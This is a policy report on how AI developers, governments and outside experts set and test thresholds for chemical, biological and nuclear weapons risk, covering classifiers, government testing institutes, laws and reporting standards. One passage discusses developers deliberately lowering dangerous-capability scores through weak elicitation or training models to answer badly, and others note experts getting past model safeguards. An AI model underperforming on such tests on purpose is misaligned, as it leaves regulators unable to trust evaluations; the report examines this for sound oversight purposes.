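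The proposed remedy keeps CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adds intermediate warning levels. Each level would cover one obstacle that now stops attackers and would depend on something a company can measure, such as how long a team takes to finish a task or how much a person must correct the model. The company would commit in advance to the result that triggers each level and the safeguards that follow. In the example above, a warning level set at five of the six abilities would flag 89% of models that have all six. It would also flag 62% of models that lack one, which is acceptable if the response is moderate.

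Mythos 5 would have crossed a threshold set at a tenfold time saving, based on the judges' estimates in the crop exercise. It might not have crossed a threshold based on how little correction the model needs, since reviewers repeatedly had to correct it. A company would also need to time teams working without the model, which Anthropic did not do.

Anthropic's 2025 policy included a checkpoint that came before its thresholds for automated AI research, based on software tasks that take two to eight hours. The current policy says it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for AI research, with less demanding safeguards, but it suggests nothing similar for weapons.

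Warning levels would have the same weakness that led Anthropic to drop fixed tests, because models may pass them all within a year and the company would again have to rely on its judgement. Someone would have to revise the levels regularly, preferably not in the weeks before a release.

Warning levels would probably have changed little for the public version of Mythos 5, because Anthropic added safeguards in June even without finding that the model had crossed CB-2. They would have mattered more for security against theft, where Anthropic's finding on CB-2 left the existing standard in place, and for Opus 5, where Anthropic went back to the older protections. In both cases, a warning level fixed in advance would have required Anthropic either to strengthen the safeguards or to explain publicly why it hadn't.

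## Government testing and secret nuclear knowledge

Anthropic can test its models on virology with questions that university scientists write and mark. It can't do the same for nuclear weapons, because much of the design knowledge is secret. In April 2024 the company began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Together they built a filter to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. It caught about 95% of them in a test that Anthropic reported in August 2025. The test measured how well the filter worked and didn't measure how much Anthropic's models could help someone build a weapon.

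The British and American governments also have institutes that test models for biological and chemical risk, often before release. Neither institute has the legal power to stop a release, and the American one has stopped publishing its results.

### How the nuclear agency helped without sharing secrets

NNSA staff spent a year questioning Anthropic's model, Claude, in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed company staff to read it. This was possible because officials can identify worrying questions without revealing the answers.

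Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic didn't want to show its users' conversations to a government agency, so the two sides tested the classifier on artificial ones. Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts from NNSA's examples, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, then Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

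The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. These percentages also reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmless. The only mistakes were the 5.2% of concerning prompts that the classifier missed, and they made up 3.8% of all prompts. If p is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.052 × p = 0.038, so p ≈ 0.73

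That leaves about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. With so few, finding no false alarms is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%.

Even a low false-positive rate matters in real use, because nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless. Suppose 1,000 in every million are dangerous, and the classifier catches 94.8% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 948 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

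The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gives no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate without knowing how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

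The 94.8% figure may also be too high. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones.

A classifier's detection rate can help a regulator decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, but not whether the model needs them, because a classifier could catch 95% of dangerous questions whether the model behind it knew a lot about nuclear weapons or nothing. Anthropic describes no uplift study, and it doesn't report what NNSA learned about Claude's abilities in its year of questioning. Amazon's uplift study included nuclear plans, but only for obtaining and moving material.

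Anthropic planned to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. The work was voluntary, and its relations with the government have since become much worse. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and President Trump outlined a six-month phase-out of government use of the company's tools. It is unclear whether the nuclear work continued.

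### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up its institute in 2023, and by late 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 leading AI systems. It relies on developers' cooperation for access before release. For example, it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute runs some tests with safety filters switched off, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, which describes this in connection with cyber testing.

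The institute designs its own chemistry and biology tests and keeps the questions private. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview, brings together two years of results:

| Test | Comparison | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 280 open-ended biology questions | Specialists, mostly with doctorates, scored 38% | Best models up to 60% better, or about 61% |
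| Troubleshooting biology experiments | Experts scored 44% | Best models almost 90% better, or a little over 80% |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | Experts scored 42% to 64% on three tasks | Models first beat experts in mid-2025 |
| Writing laboratory procedures | A marking scheme from 1 to 10, where less than 5 means that something essential is missing | First workable procedures in late 2024 |

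An AI judge marks the procedures, which could be a weakness because a procedure may look right on paper and still fail. The institute therefore had some of the procedures carried out in a laboratory to check the marks. Few other written tests include such a check.

The institute also tested how much AI helps people write such procedures. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology procedure as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is strong evidence that AI gives some benefit, but the institute doesn't report either group's success rate. An odds ratio of 4.7 could mean a rise from 10% to 34%, or from 40% to 76%.

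The evidence on practical work is much weaker. The institute reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and doesn't say how many would have succeeded without AI, so the result doesn't measure uplift. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were more motivated. Active Site found no significant link between the amount of AI use and success at growing cells.

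The institute's work on safeguards gives a clearer measure, which is how long experts need to get past them. Its experts succeeded with every system they tested, but for requests about biological misuse they needed 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. A rule could set a minimum number of hours, though it would have to specify how skilled the testers must be. The institute also warns that a model that complies with a dangerous request may still give a wrong answer, or one that a novice couldn't use.

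The report mostly shows trends without naming the models behind each result, so readers can see that the best models overtook experts but not which companies made them. The institute also assesses models against developers' own thresholds, but the report leaves out those results, which would be especially useful to anyone checking a company's decision.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

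The American institute has a similar role but far less money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to work with it in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both arrangements continue under updated terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

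By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from several agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. CAISI could therefore use secret knowledge in a test, as NNSA did with Claude. But the announcement doesn't say who writes the biological and chemical tests or what score would cause concern. It describes the results as a way of encouraging "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can release a model whatever CAISI finds.

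The centre's position has weakened since May. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

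Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please AI companies. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but outsiders are unlikely to notice interference if the centre publishes nothing. The White House has been secretive about testing in general. It finished a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August and had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

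### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more between them, mostly in credits for using their models. The lab will start by working to detect new biological threats earlier and to develop vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that makes AI models for biology, will work with it on research (St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Great Britain*).

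The AI Security Institute, which receives another £120 million, remains responsible for testing models before release, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. The biosecurity lab's stated tasks don't include such testing.

The companies' share could still affect the lab's independence. If they deliver everything they have promised, they will provide two thirds of the £300 million total. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the credits can only be spent on the companies' own models. The lab will therefore probably build its tools around those models and find it hard to switch. This is a modest problem for vaccine research, but it would be a serious one if ministers asked the lab whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model was safe to release, because a negative answer could offend a company the lab depended on.

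The government says the lab will be an "independent, non-profit organisation" with enough autonomy to move quickly. A scientific advisory committee with members from universities, charities and industry will support it, and the government has promised details later. The announcement contains no rule on conflicts of interest or on whether a company can withdraw its credits after an unwelcome finding. The government could settle much of this by making the companies commit their credits for a fixed period and guaranteeing the lab's right to publish.

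### Secret tests and outside checks

Government testers have good reasons to keep their questions secret. A secret test, like SecureBio's private question sets, is harder for developers to train on. Questions about the most dangerous steps could also help an attacker, especially if the answers leaked with them.

But secrecy also hides mistakes. Outsiders can't find a wrong answer in the key, object to an unfair question or notice that the tester has made the test easier. A developer might blame a failure on a bad test, and the public might suspect that a pass came from a lenient one, but neither could check.

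The risk is greater when one body controls the whole process. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order doesn't cover CBRN weapons, but the same objection would apply to a nuclear test run entirely by NNSA.

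A secret test can also leak to the developer, who can record any questions a tester sends to a model on the developer's servers. The tester can prevent this by running the model on its own secure computers, but then the developer has to trust the government with the model's weights. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. Such methods could protect both sides' secrets, but they wouldn't show whether the questions were good.

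One compromise is to publish the method and the score but not the questions. The UK institute already publishes much of its method, including the number of questions, the experts' scores and how often it repeats each test. To support a deployment threshold, it would also have to publish each model's score, the version tested and a cut-off chosen in advance.

The tester could also release a random half of the less hazardous questions and keep the other half private. Suppose each half has 150 questions and a model scores 70% on the public half and 55% on the private half. The standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance and suggests that the model has seen the public questions. The tester would then use the private score.

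If some questions are too dangerous to publish at all, the tester could bring in outside reviewers with security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists proposes this for the cyber test. The reviewers would come from government-funded research centres that take no money from the developers they assess, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. Reviewers of a CBRN test could check the questions, the marking and the cut-off, then publish a short verdict. This would add time and cost before a release. The reviewers would be more independent of the companies than of the government, so using them wouldn't fully resolve worries about political pressure.

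Tests that use harmless stand-in tasks can be checked most openly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a task with harmless bacteria that another laboratory could repeat. NIST has also set up a group on chemical and biological security where outside organisations can share testing methods, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

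Open stand-ins for secret tests are harder to design for nuclear weapons, because only someone with clearance can tell how closely an open physics or engineering problem resembles the secret one. NNSA could help by giving about ten models both a secret test and an open one, then publishing how well the scores agree. If models that did well on one also did well on the other, developers could use the open test for routine checks and keep the secret test for models near the cut-off. NNSA would have to repeat the comparison as models improved, because a model could learn to solve the open problems without getting better at the secret ones.

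## Laws and reporting standards that call for thresholds

Rules in the European Union, California and New York now call on large AI developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risks, including CBRN weapons. None specifies a test or a score, so developers choose what to measure and which results should trigger safeguards. Outside experts have been more precise on the narrower question of how developers should report their tests. In August 2025, a group of them published a checklist of 28 criteria that anyone can use to grade a system card.

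### What the rules leave to developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Most leading developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

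That chapter lists CBRN attacks and accidents among four risks that every developer who signs the Code must assess. For each risk, the developer must set tiers that are "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable", including at least one higher than the model has reached. The Code doesn't set the tiers itself, so the developer writes them, justifies them in a framework and sends the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

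The requirement to have a tier that has not yet been reached could be difficult for the leading companies. OpenAI's best models are already at its High level, and most of its tests for the next level, Critical, have no cut-off. Anthropic is in much the same position with its threshold for novel weapons. The tier that matters most for their next models is therefore the hardest to call measurable.

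Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Developers set their own thresholds and can release a model without the Commission's consent, but the Commission can object to a threshold afterwards. It can demand documents, test the model, require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The word "measurable" gives it firmer grounds for objecting to a vague tier than to a precise one that is too high.

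California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk.

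The bill also sets a baseline by excluding information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source other than a general-purpose AI model. Information that only rival chatbots provide still counts, so a developer can't excuse a new model by pointing to what existing ones already reveal. But like "significantly" in company policies, the bill's terms "expert-level" and "materially" have no defined measure.

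New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's definitions. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Neither state requires an independent audit of a company's thresholds. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but they decide how much to use them.

| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
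|---|---|---|---|
| Harm defined | CBRN attacks or accidents, with no minimum toll | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | As in California |
| Capability defined | By the developer, in measurable tiers | "Expert-level assistance"; the developer sets the thresholds | As in California |
| Test named | None | None | None |
| Score given | None | None | None |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can intervene | No audit; the attorney general can seek fines | No audit; a state office oversees developers |

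Legislators wrote technical numbers into these rules to determine which developers the rules cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's cut-off is 10²⁶, and its duty to publish thresholds applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anyone with the training records and the accounts can check these figures, but they are poor measures of how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

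California's approach may encourage vague thresholds. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be easier to prove against a company that had promised to add safeguards at 80% on a named test than against one that had promised to act on "meaningful" uplift. The state also has no clear power to reject a threshold for being too high.

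In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable. An auditor could check that a company had followed its own procedures, but would need a stated threshold to compare with a model's test results.

### Grading the companies' frameworks

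Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve company frameworks to find out what they commit the companies to. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR's comparison of the same companies' policies describes what the policies have in common but doesn't grade them.

Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so most of them could improve a lot by adopting what others already do.

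Meta scored highest on the criteria for risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, but got only 22%. It did best because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each risk domain. OpenAI (16%) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI (13%) gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company states what probability of such an event would be unacceptable. California's definition doesn't either, so a company that copied it into a framework would probably score about the same.

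Stelling and colleagues criticize companies for describing their risk tolerance with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a condition that an outsider could check. The capability thresholds are often just as vague. "Meaningful uplift" is a typical phrase, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their thresholds. No company commits to a figure for how well its safeguards must work, such as the largest share of attempts that may get past them.

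Some frameworks have become less precise over time. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold named specific kinds of help and weapons, while the later one refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose scores on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. We don't know why xAI removed them, but a company that publishes a numerical threshold risks outsiders seeing when its model passes it.

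Revisions can also be improvements, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its fixed tests and published its reasons. But when a company changes its wording without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

### Does the scoring reward numbers for their own sake?

Defining the tolerance is worth 80% of the mark for risk tolerance, divided equally among three items. The first is for stating the tolerance in words or as a scenario, the second for giving a probability, and the third for giving both severity and probability as numbers. The remaining 20% is for how the company arrived at its tolerance, for example by consulting the public or regulators.

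A company that described its risk tolerance perfectly, but only in words, would get full marks on just the first item, about 27% of the total. A company that said it would accept a 10% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, and gave no reasons, could get full marks on all three items and score 80%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company could score well with a threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it.

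A separate criterion is whether companies show that their thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below the tolerance. The second company would presumably fail this criterion, but it counts for only about 3% of the overall score.

There is still a reasonable case for giving a company credit for stating a risk tolerance, even a bad one. A company that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but nobody else can see what that level is. If a company published a tolerance of a 10% chance of a million deaths, critics could attack it that day, and they would notice if the company later raised it to 20%.

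For biology, though, the two numerical items require something that nobody can yet justify well, as Anterola and colleagues found. SaferAI's researchers partly accept this. They suggest that scores in this part of the study may be low because the necessary methods don't exist yet, whereas companies could already copy a risk committee or an internal audit from other industries.

The low scores for numerical capability thresholds are therefore fairer than those for risk tolerance, because a company can put a number on a test result without knowing the probability of an attack. OpenAI's score of 25% is still a little harsh, because SaferAI graded only the frameworks and didn't count the cut-offs that OpenAI publishes in its system cards.

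Missing numbers account for only a small part of the low overall scores. The items that ask directly for a number, on tolerance, capabilities and safeguards together, make up less than 9% of the total marks. The frameworks lost far more marks on matters that need no measurement. For example, all twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

The percentages depend heavily on what the graders count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%, because its scores also reflect what companies do outside their frameworks. SaferAI had also helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so readers can check them.

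### How outside experts wrote STREAM

STREAM, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is much more specific than any of the laws or frameworks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers only question-set tests of chemical and biological ability. Its eight authors include researchers from GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford University. None worked for an AI developer, but commenters on the draft included people at leading AI companies.

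They began with a checklist that Righetti, one of the eight, had already made for reports on CBRN tests. The three lead authors each extended it independently, adding what they had found missing from recent system cards, and then merged their versions. They sent the result to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and revised it in response. Five people then used a near-final version to grade two real system cards, and the authors clarified the wording that had caused problems.

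The 23 experts advised on STREAM but did not vote, and its authors had the final say. STREAM therefore shows what a small group could write after wide consultation, which is easier than getting companies and governments to sign the same text.

The authors wanted a standard that a company couldn't satisfy with empty phrases and that two graders would usually apply in the same way. They therefore replaced general questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with ones that have a definite answer, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. Most criteria have a minimum, which earns half a point, and further details that earn a full point:

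| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a score | Whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | Which scores would show this, why, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Test content | One example question with an answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the example is typical |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, sampling methods and other techniques used | Detailed settings, including limits on time and computation |
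| Human baseline | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Conditions for the baseline | Time allowed and resources available | What motivated people to do well, and how long they took |
| Interpretation | Which evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

Other criteria cover how the tests were scored, which version was tested, which safeguards were on and the margin of error. A report should also state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether its members disagreed about them. Developers must predict how much better the model might perform after three to six months of improved elicitation, or after one or two years for open-weight models.

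Under the elicitation criteria, developers should disclose which tools a model had and how far refusals affected the test. Such details changed some of the results discussed earlier. Astra's web access changed its result on World Class Bio, and GPT-Rosalind-6's refusals changed its result on the biorisk test.

Developers can leave out anything that might help an attacker. To get credit for the omitted material, they must show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. This would suit the secret tests that governments run, because readers who can't see the questions could still learn that someone outside the company had checked them.

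STREAM does not yet cover red-teaming or human uplift studies, which provide the most direct evidence for a threshold about novices. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Many interviewees considered planning exercises on paper "highly dubious" as stand-ins for a real attack, a criticism that would apply to Amazon's four-domain study.

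### How system cards scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's authors later used it to grade the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two of them usually graded each test separately, and all three then settled any differences. The companies could object before the grades became final.

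The table shows each card's best-reported test. A criterion counts if the card met it at least partly:

| System card | Criteria met at least partly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | 26% |

These were among the most detailed cards available at the time, so the average was probably worse. They also came out before STREAM, so the companies hadn't known what graders would look for. The cards did better taken together. Of the 23 criteria that the graders compared across the cards, 16 were at least partly met by one or more cards and eight were fully met, so companies could improve by copying one another, as with the frameworks.

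The o3 card shows how a missing detail can hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor, o1, an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both scored 59%, so a reader who saw only the card would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1. When SecureBio gave both models the all-or-nothing version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not following SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only after the card came out.

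Google's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. The graders added them and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison needs some caution because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, the added scores suggest that the model matches specialists on these tests, whereas the card showed only steady improvement over earlier models.

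No card met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or specific results that would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic's card reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so a reader couldn't tell whether the questions required recall or planning.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also calls for an example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. All three companies belong to the Forum, so asking them for an example question is not an extreme demand.

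### Why a reporting standard was easier to agree on

STREAM leaves open how much risk is acceptable. It can do this because people who think current models are harmless and people who think they are dangerous can both want to know how many questions a test had. They would disagree about the score at which a developer should stop a release, because the right score depends on how likely attacks are, how well safeguards work and how much the public gains from the model.

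Reporting also burdens a company much less than a threshold does. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that many of its criteria take only a few sentences to meet, while a threshold can delay a product for months. STREAM grades the report, so no model can fail it. A developer could get a perfect score by fully describing a poor test of a dangerous model, and McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

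A reporting standard can also record a disagreement without resolving it, while a threshold has to produce one answer. Under STREAM, for example, a company should report it when part of its safety team thinks a model is too dangerous to release.

The standard comes close to requiring thresholds. To get full credit, a developer must state which scores would suggest a dangerous ability and what results would have changed its conclusion, preferably before running the test. The standard includes a sample rule, with invented numbers, that moves a model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. Each company would fill in its own figure, so nobody had to agree to that one.

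This is also the part of STREAM that the companies had done the least to meet. The experts agreed that a developer should name a result that would have reversed its conclusion. The companies already reported some information on test formats and scores, but none of the three cards gave specific results of this kind.

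## How outside experts can write a threshold that can be tested

STREAM asks developers to state which test result would change their conclusion, but it lets each company choose that result. A government that wants a binding threshold can either set a measurable criterion itself, or tell developers to keep the risk "acceptable" and then judge each model individually. The second option is easier to write and wouldn't go out of date when the tests do, but nobody could say in advance which models it would stop.

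### Can a standard work without measurable criteria?

A developer that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that setting the limit beforehand prevents this motivated reasoning. Their argument is about limits on risk, but it applies equally to test scores, and it is why Amazon fixed its criteria before its study.

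Outsiders also need a criterion to check the decision. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long, yet thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant. Readers can't interpret a score of 60% unless they know which score would have worried the developer.

Vague terms also make companies' thresholds hard to compare. In the policies that the Frontier Model Forum published side by side in May 2025, Microsoft's High level resembled OpenAI's. It covered meaningful help for someone with, for example, a science or engineering education. Microsoft's Critical level applied if a model significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person. The same result with the same beginners could count as High at OpenAI and Critical at Microsoft, depending on whom Microsoft regards as low-skilled.

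One argument against numerical thresholds is that the tests measure harm only indirectly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes model tests as "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where tacit knowledge matters.

A binding cut-off would also give developers a reason to aim for a low score, because a high one could delay a product. The usual worry with AI tests is the opposite, that companies train on the questions to score higher. To lower its score, a company could put little effort into elicitation, or train the model to refuse or to answer badly. Koessler and colleagues expect the same problem with limits on risk, because a company can use the uncertainty in a risk estimate to get the answer it wants and then present that answer as a calculation.

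Tests also saturate, as the Virology Capabilities Test has. A precise number can look more scientific than it is. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. This 100,000-fold difference comes from how regulators weigh benefits, costs and caution, so measurement can't resolve it.

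These are good objections to basing the decision on a number alone, but much weaker reasons for having no numbers, because a developer's overall judgement draws on the same imperfect tests and the developer has the same interest in the outcome. Google DeepMind calls its CBRN decision on Gemini 3 Pro "holistic" and "expert-led", but the experts looked at question sets, red-teaming and an early laboratory result.

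So a standard without measurable criteria could work if someone independent applied it and could refuse a release. None of the laws or testing arrangements described so far gives an outsider that power before release, except perhaps informally. While developers judge their own models, a standard without measurable criteria lets them decide each case as they like. Measurable criteria are therefore necessary for now, though the final decision doesn't have to rest on them alone.

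### Numbers that leave room for judgement

Koessler and colleagues recommend that limits on risk "inform" decisions, but not "determine" them, until risk estimates become more reliable.

The mildest consequence of exceeding a threshold is a review. The developer has to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests, possibly with outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum recommends something similar, saying companies should use the shared biology threshold mainly to decide whether they need further assessment or safeguards. A badly chosen number does little damage here because the worst result is an unnecessary review. But the developer could complete the review, learn nothing decisive and release the model anyway.

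A presumption is stricter than a review. If a model exceeds the limit, the regulator treats it as having the dangerous capability unless the developer shows otherwise. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for CBRN weapons, the developer must therefore add safeguards, whereas after an inconclusive review it may go ahead.

The third option is a safety case with no fixed number. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the developer has reduced severe risks to an appropriate level. It can include evidence that no one foresaw when writing the rule, such as evidence about a new kind of safeguard. Its value depends on who assesses it, and at Google DeepMind an internal body does so. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the 2026 version, criticises the framework for relying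 on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

British nuclear regulation combines numbers with argument. As Koessler and colleagues describe it, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those figures, the operator must argue that it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This middle band is wide, with an upper limit 100 times the lower one, and critics say the duty within it is vague and can stifle innovation.

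AI regulators could copy this structure but not the figures. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from records of component failures, but there is almost no record of CBRN attacks using AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using a risk limit to help set a capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold for decisions. Translating the risk limit into a test score requires forecasts like those the Forecasting Research Institute collected, which are uncertain.

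A presumption seems best for models that stay on the developer's servers. It commits the developer in advance while allowing that the test may be wrong.

### A draft clause

The clause below applies to help with known biological weapons. Its numbers are invented.

| Part | Draft wording | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person with a science degree but no training in the field, who has funding and up to a year | Security specialist |
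| Task | Solving practical problems in harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills | Scientist |
| Baseline | Today's internet, without generative AI | Policymaker, after a scientist confirms that a trial can reproduce it |
| Test and version | Version 1 of a private set of 400 questions, given to the model that the developer plans to release | Scientist |
| Elicitation and refusals | The best tools and most computation that customers will get; a variant of the model that does not refuse | Independent tester |
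| Cut-off and statistical rule | The developer must show with 95% confidence that the score is below 80% | Scientist for the cut-off, policymaker for the confidence level |
| Consequence | Otherwise the regulator presumes that the model has the capability, and the developer must apply listed safeguards. A human study can rebut the presumption if it shows with 95% confidence that uplift is below 5 percentage points | Policymaker |
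| Form of deployment | Access through the developer's servers; a separate clause covers published weights | Policymaker and security specialist |
| Retest date | After six months, or sooner if the model or its tools change materially | Independent tester |
| Who may overrule | Only the regulator, with published reasons, in either direction | Policymaker |

Policymakers first need to say how much added risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide this. They recommend stating the limit as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in a common cause of death kills far more people than a 5% rise in a rare one. They also warn that a limit on harm within 12 months could miss biological weapons that take several years to develop.

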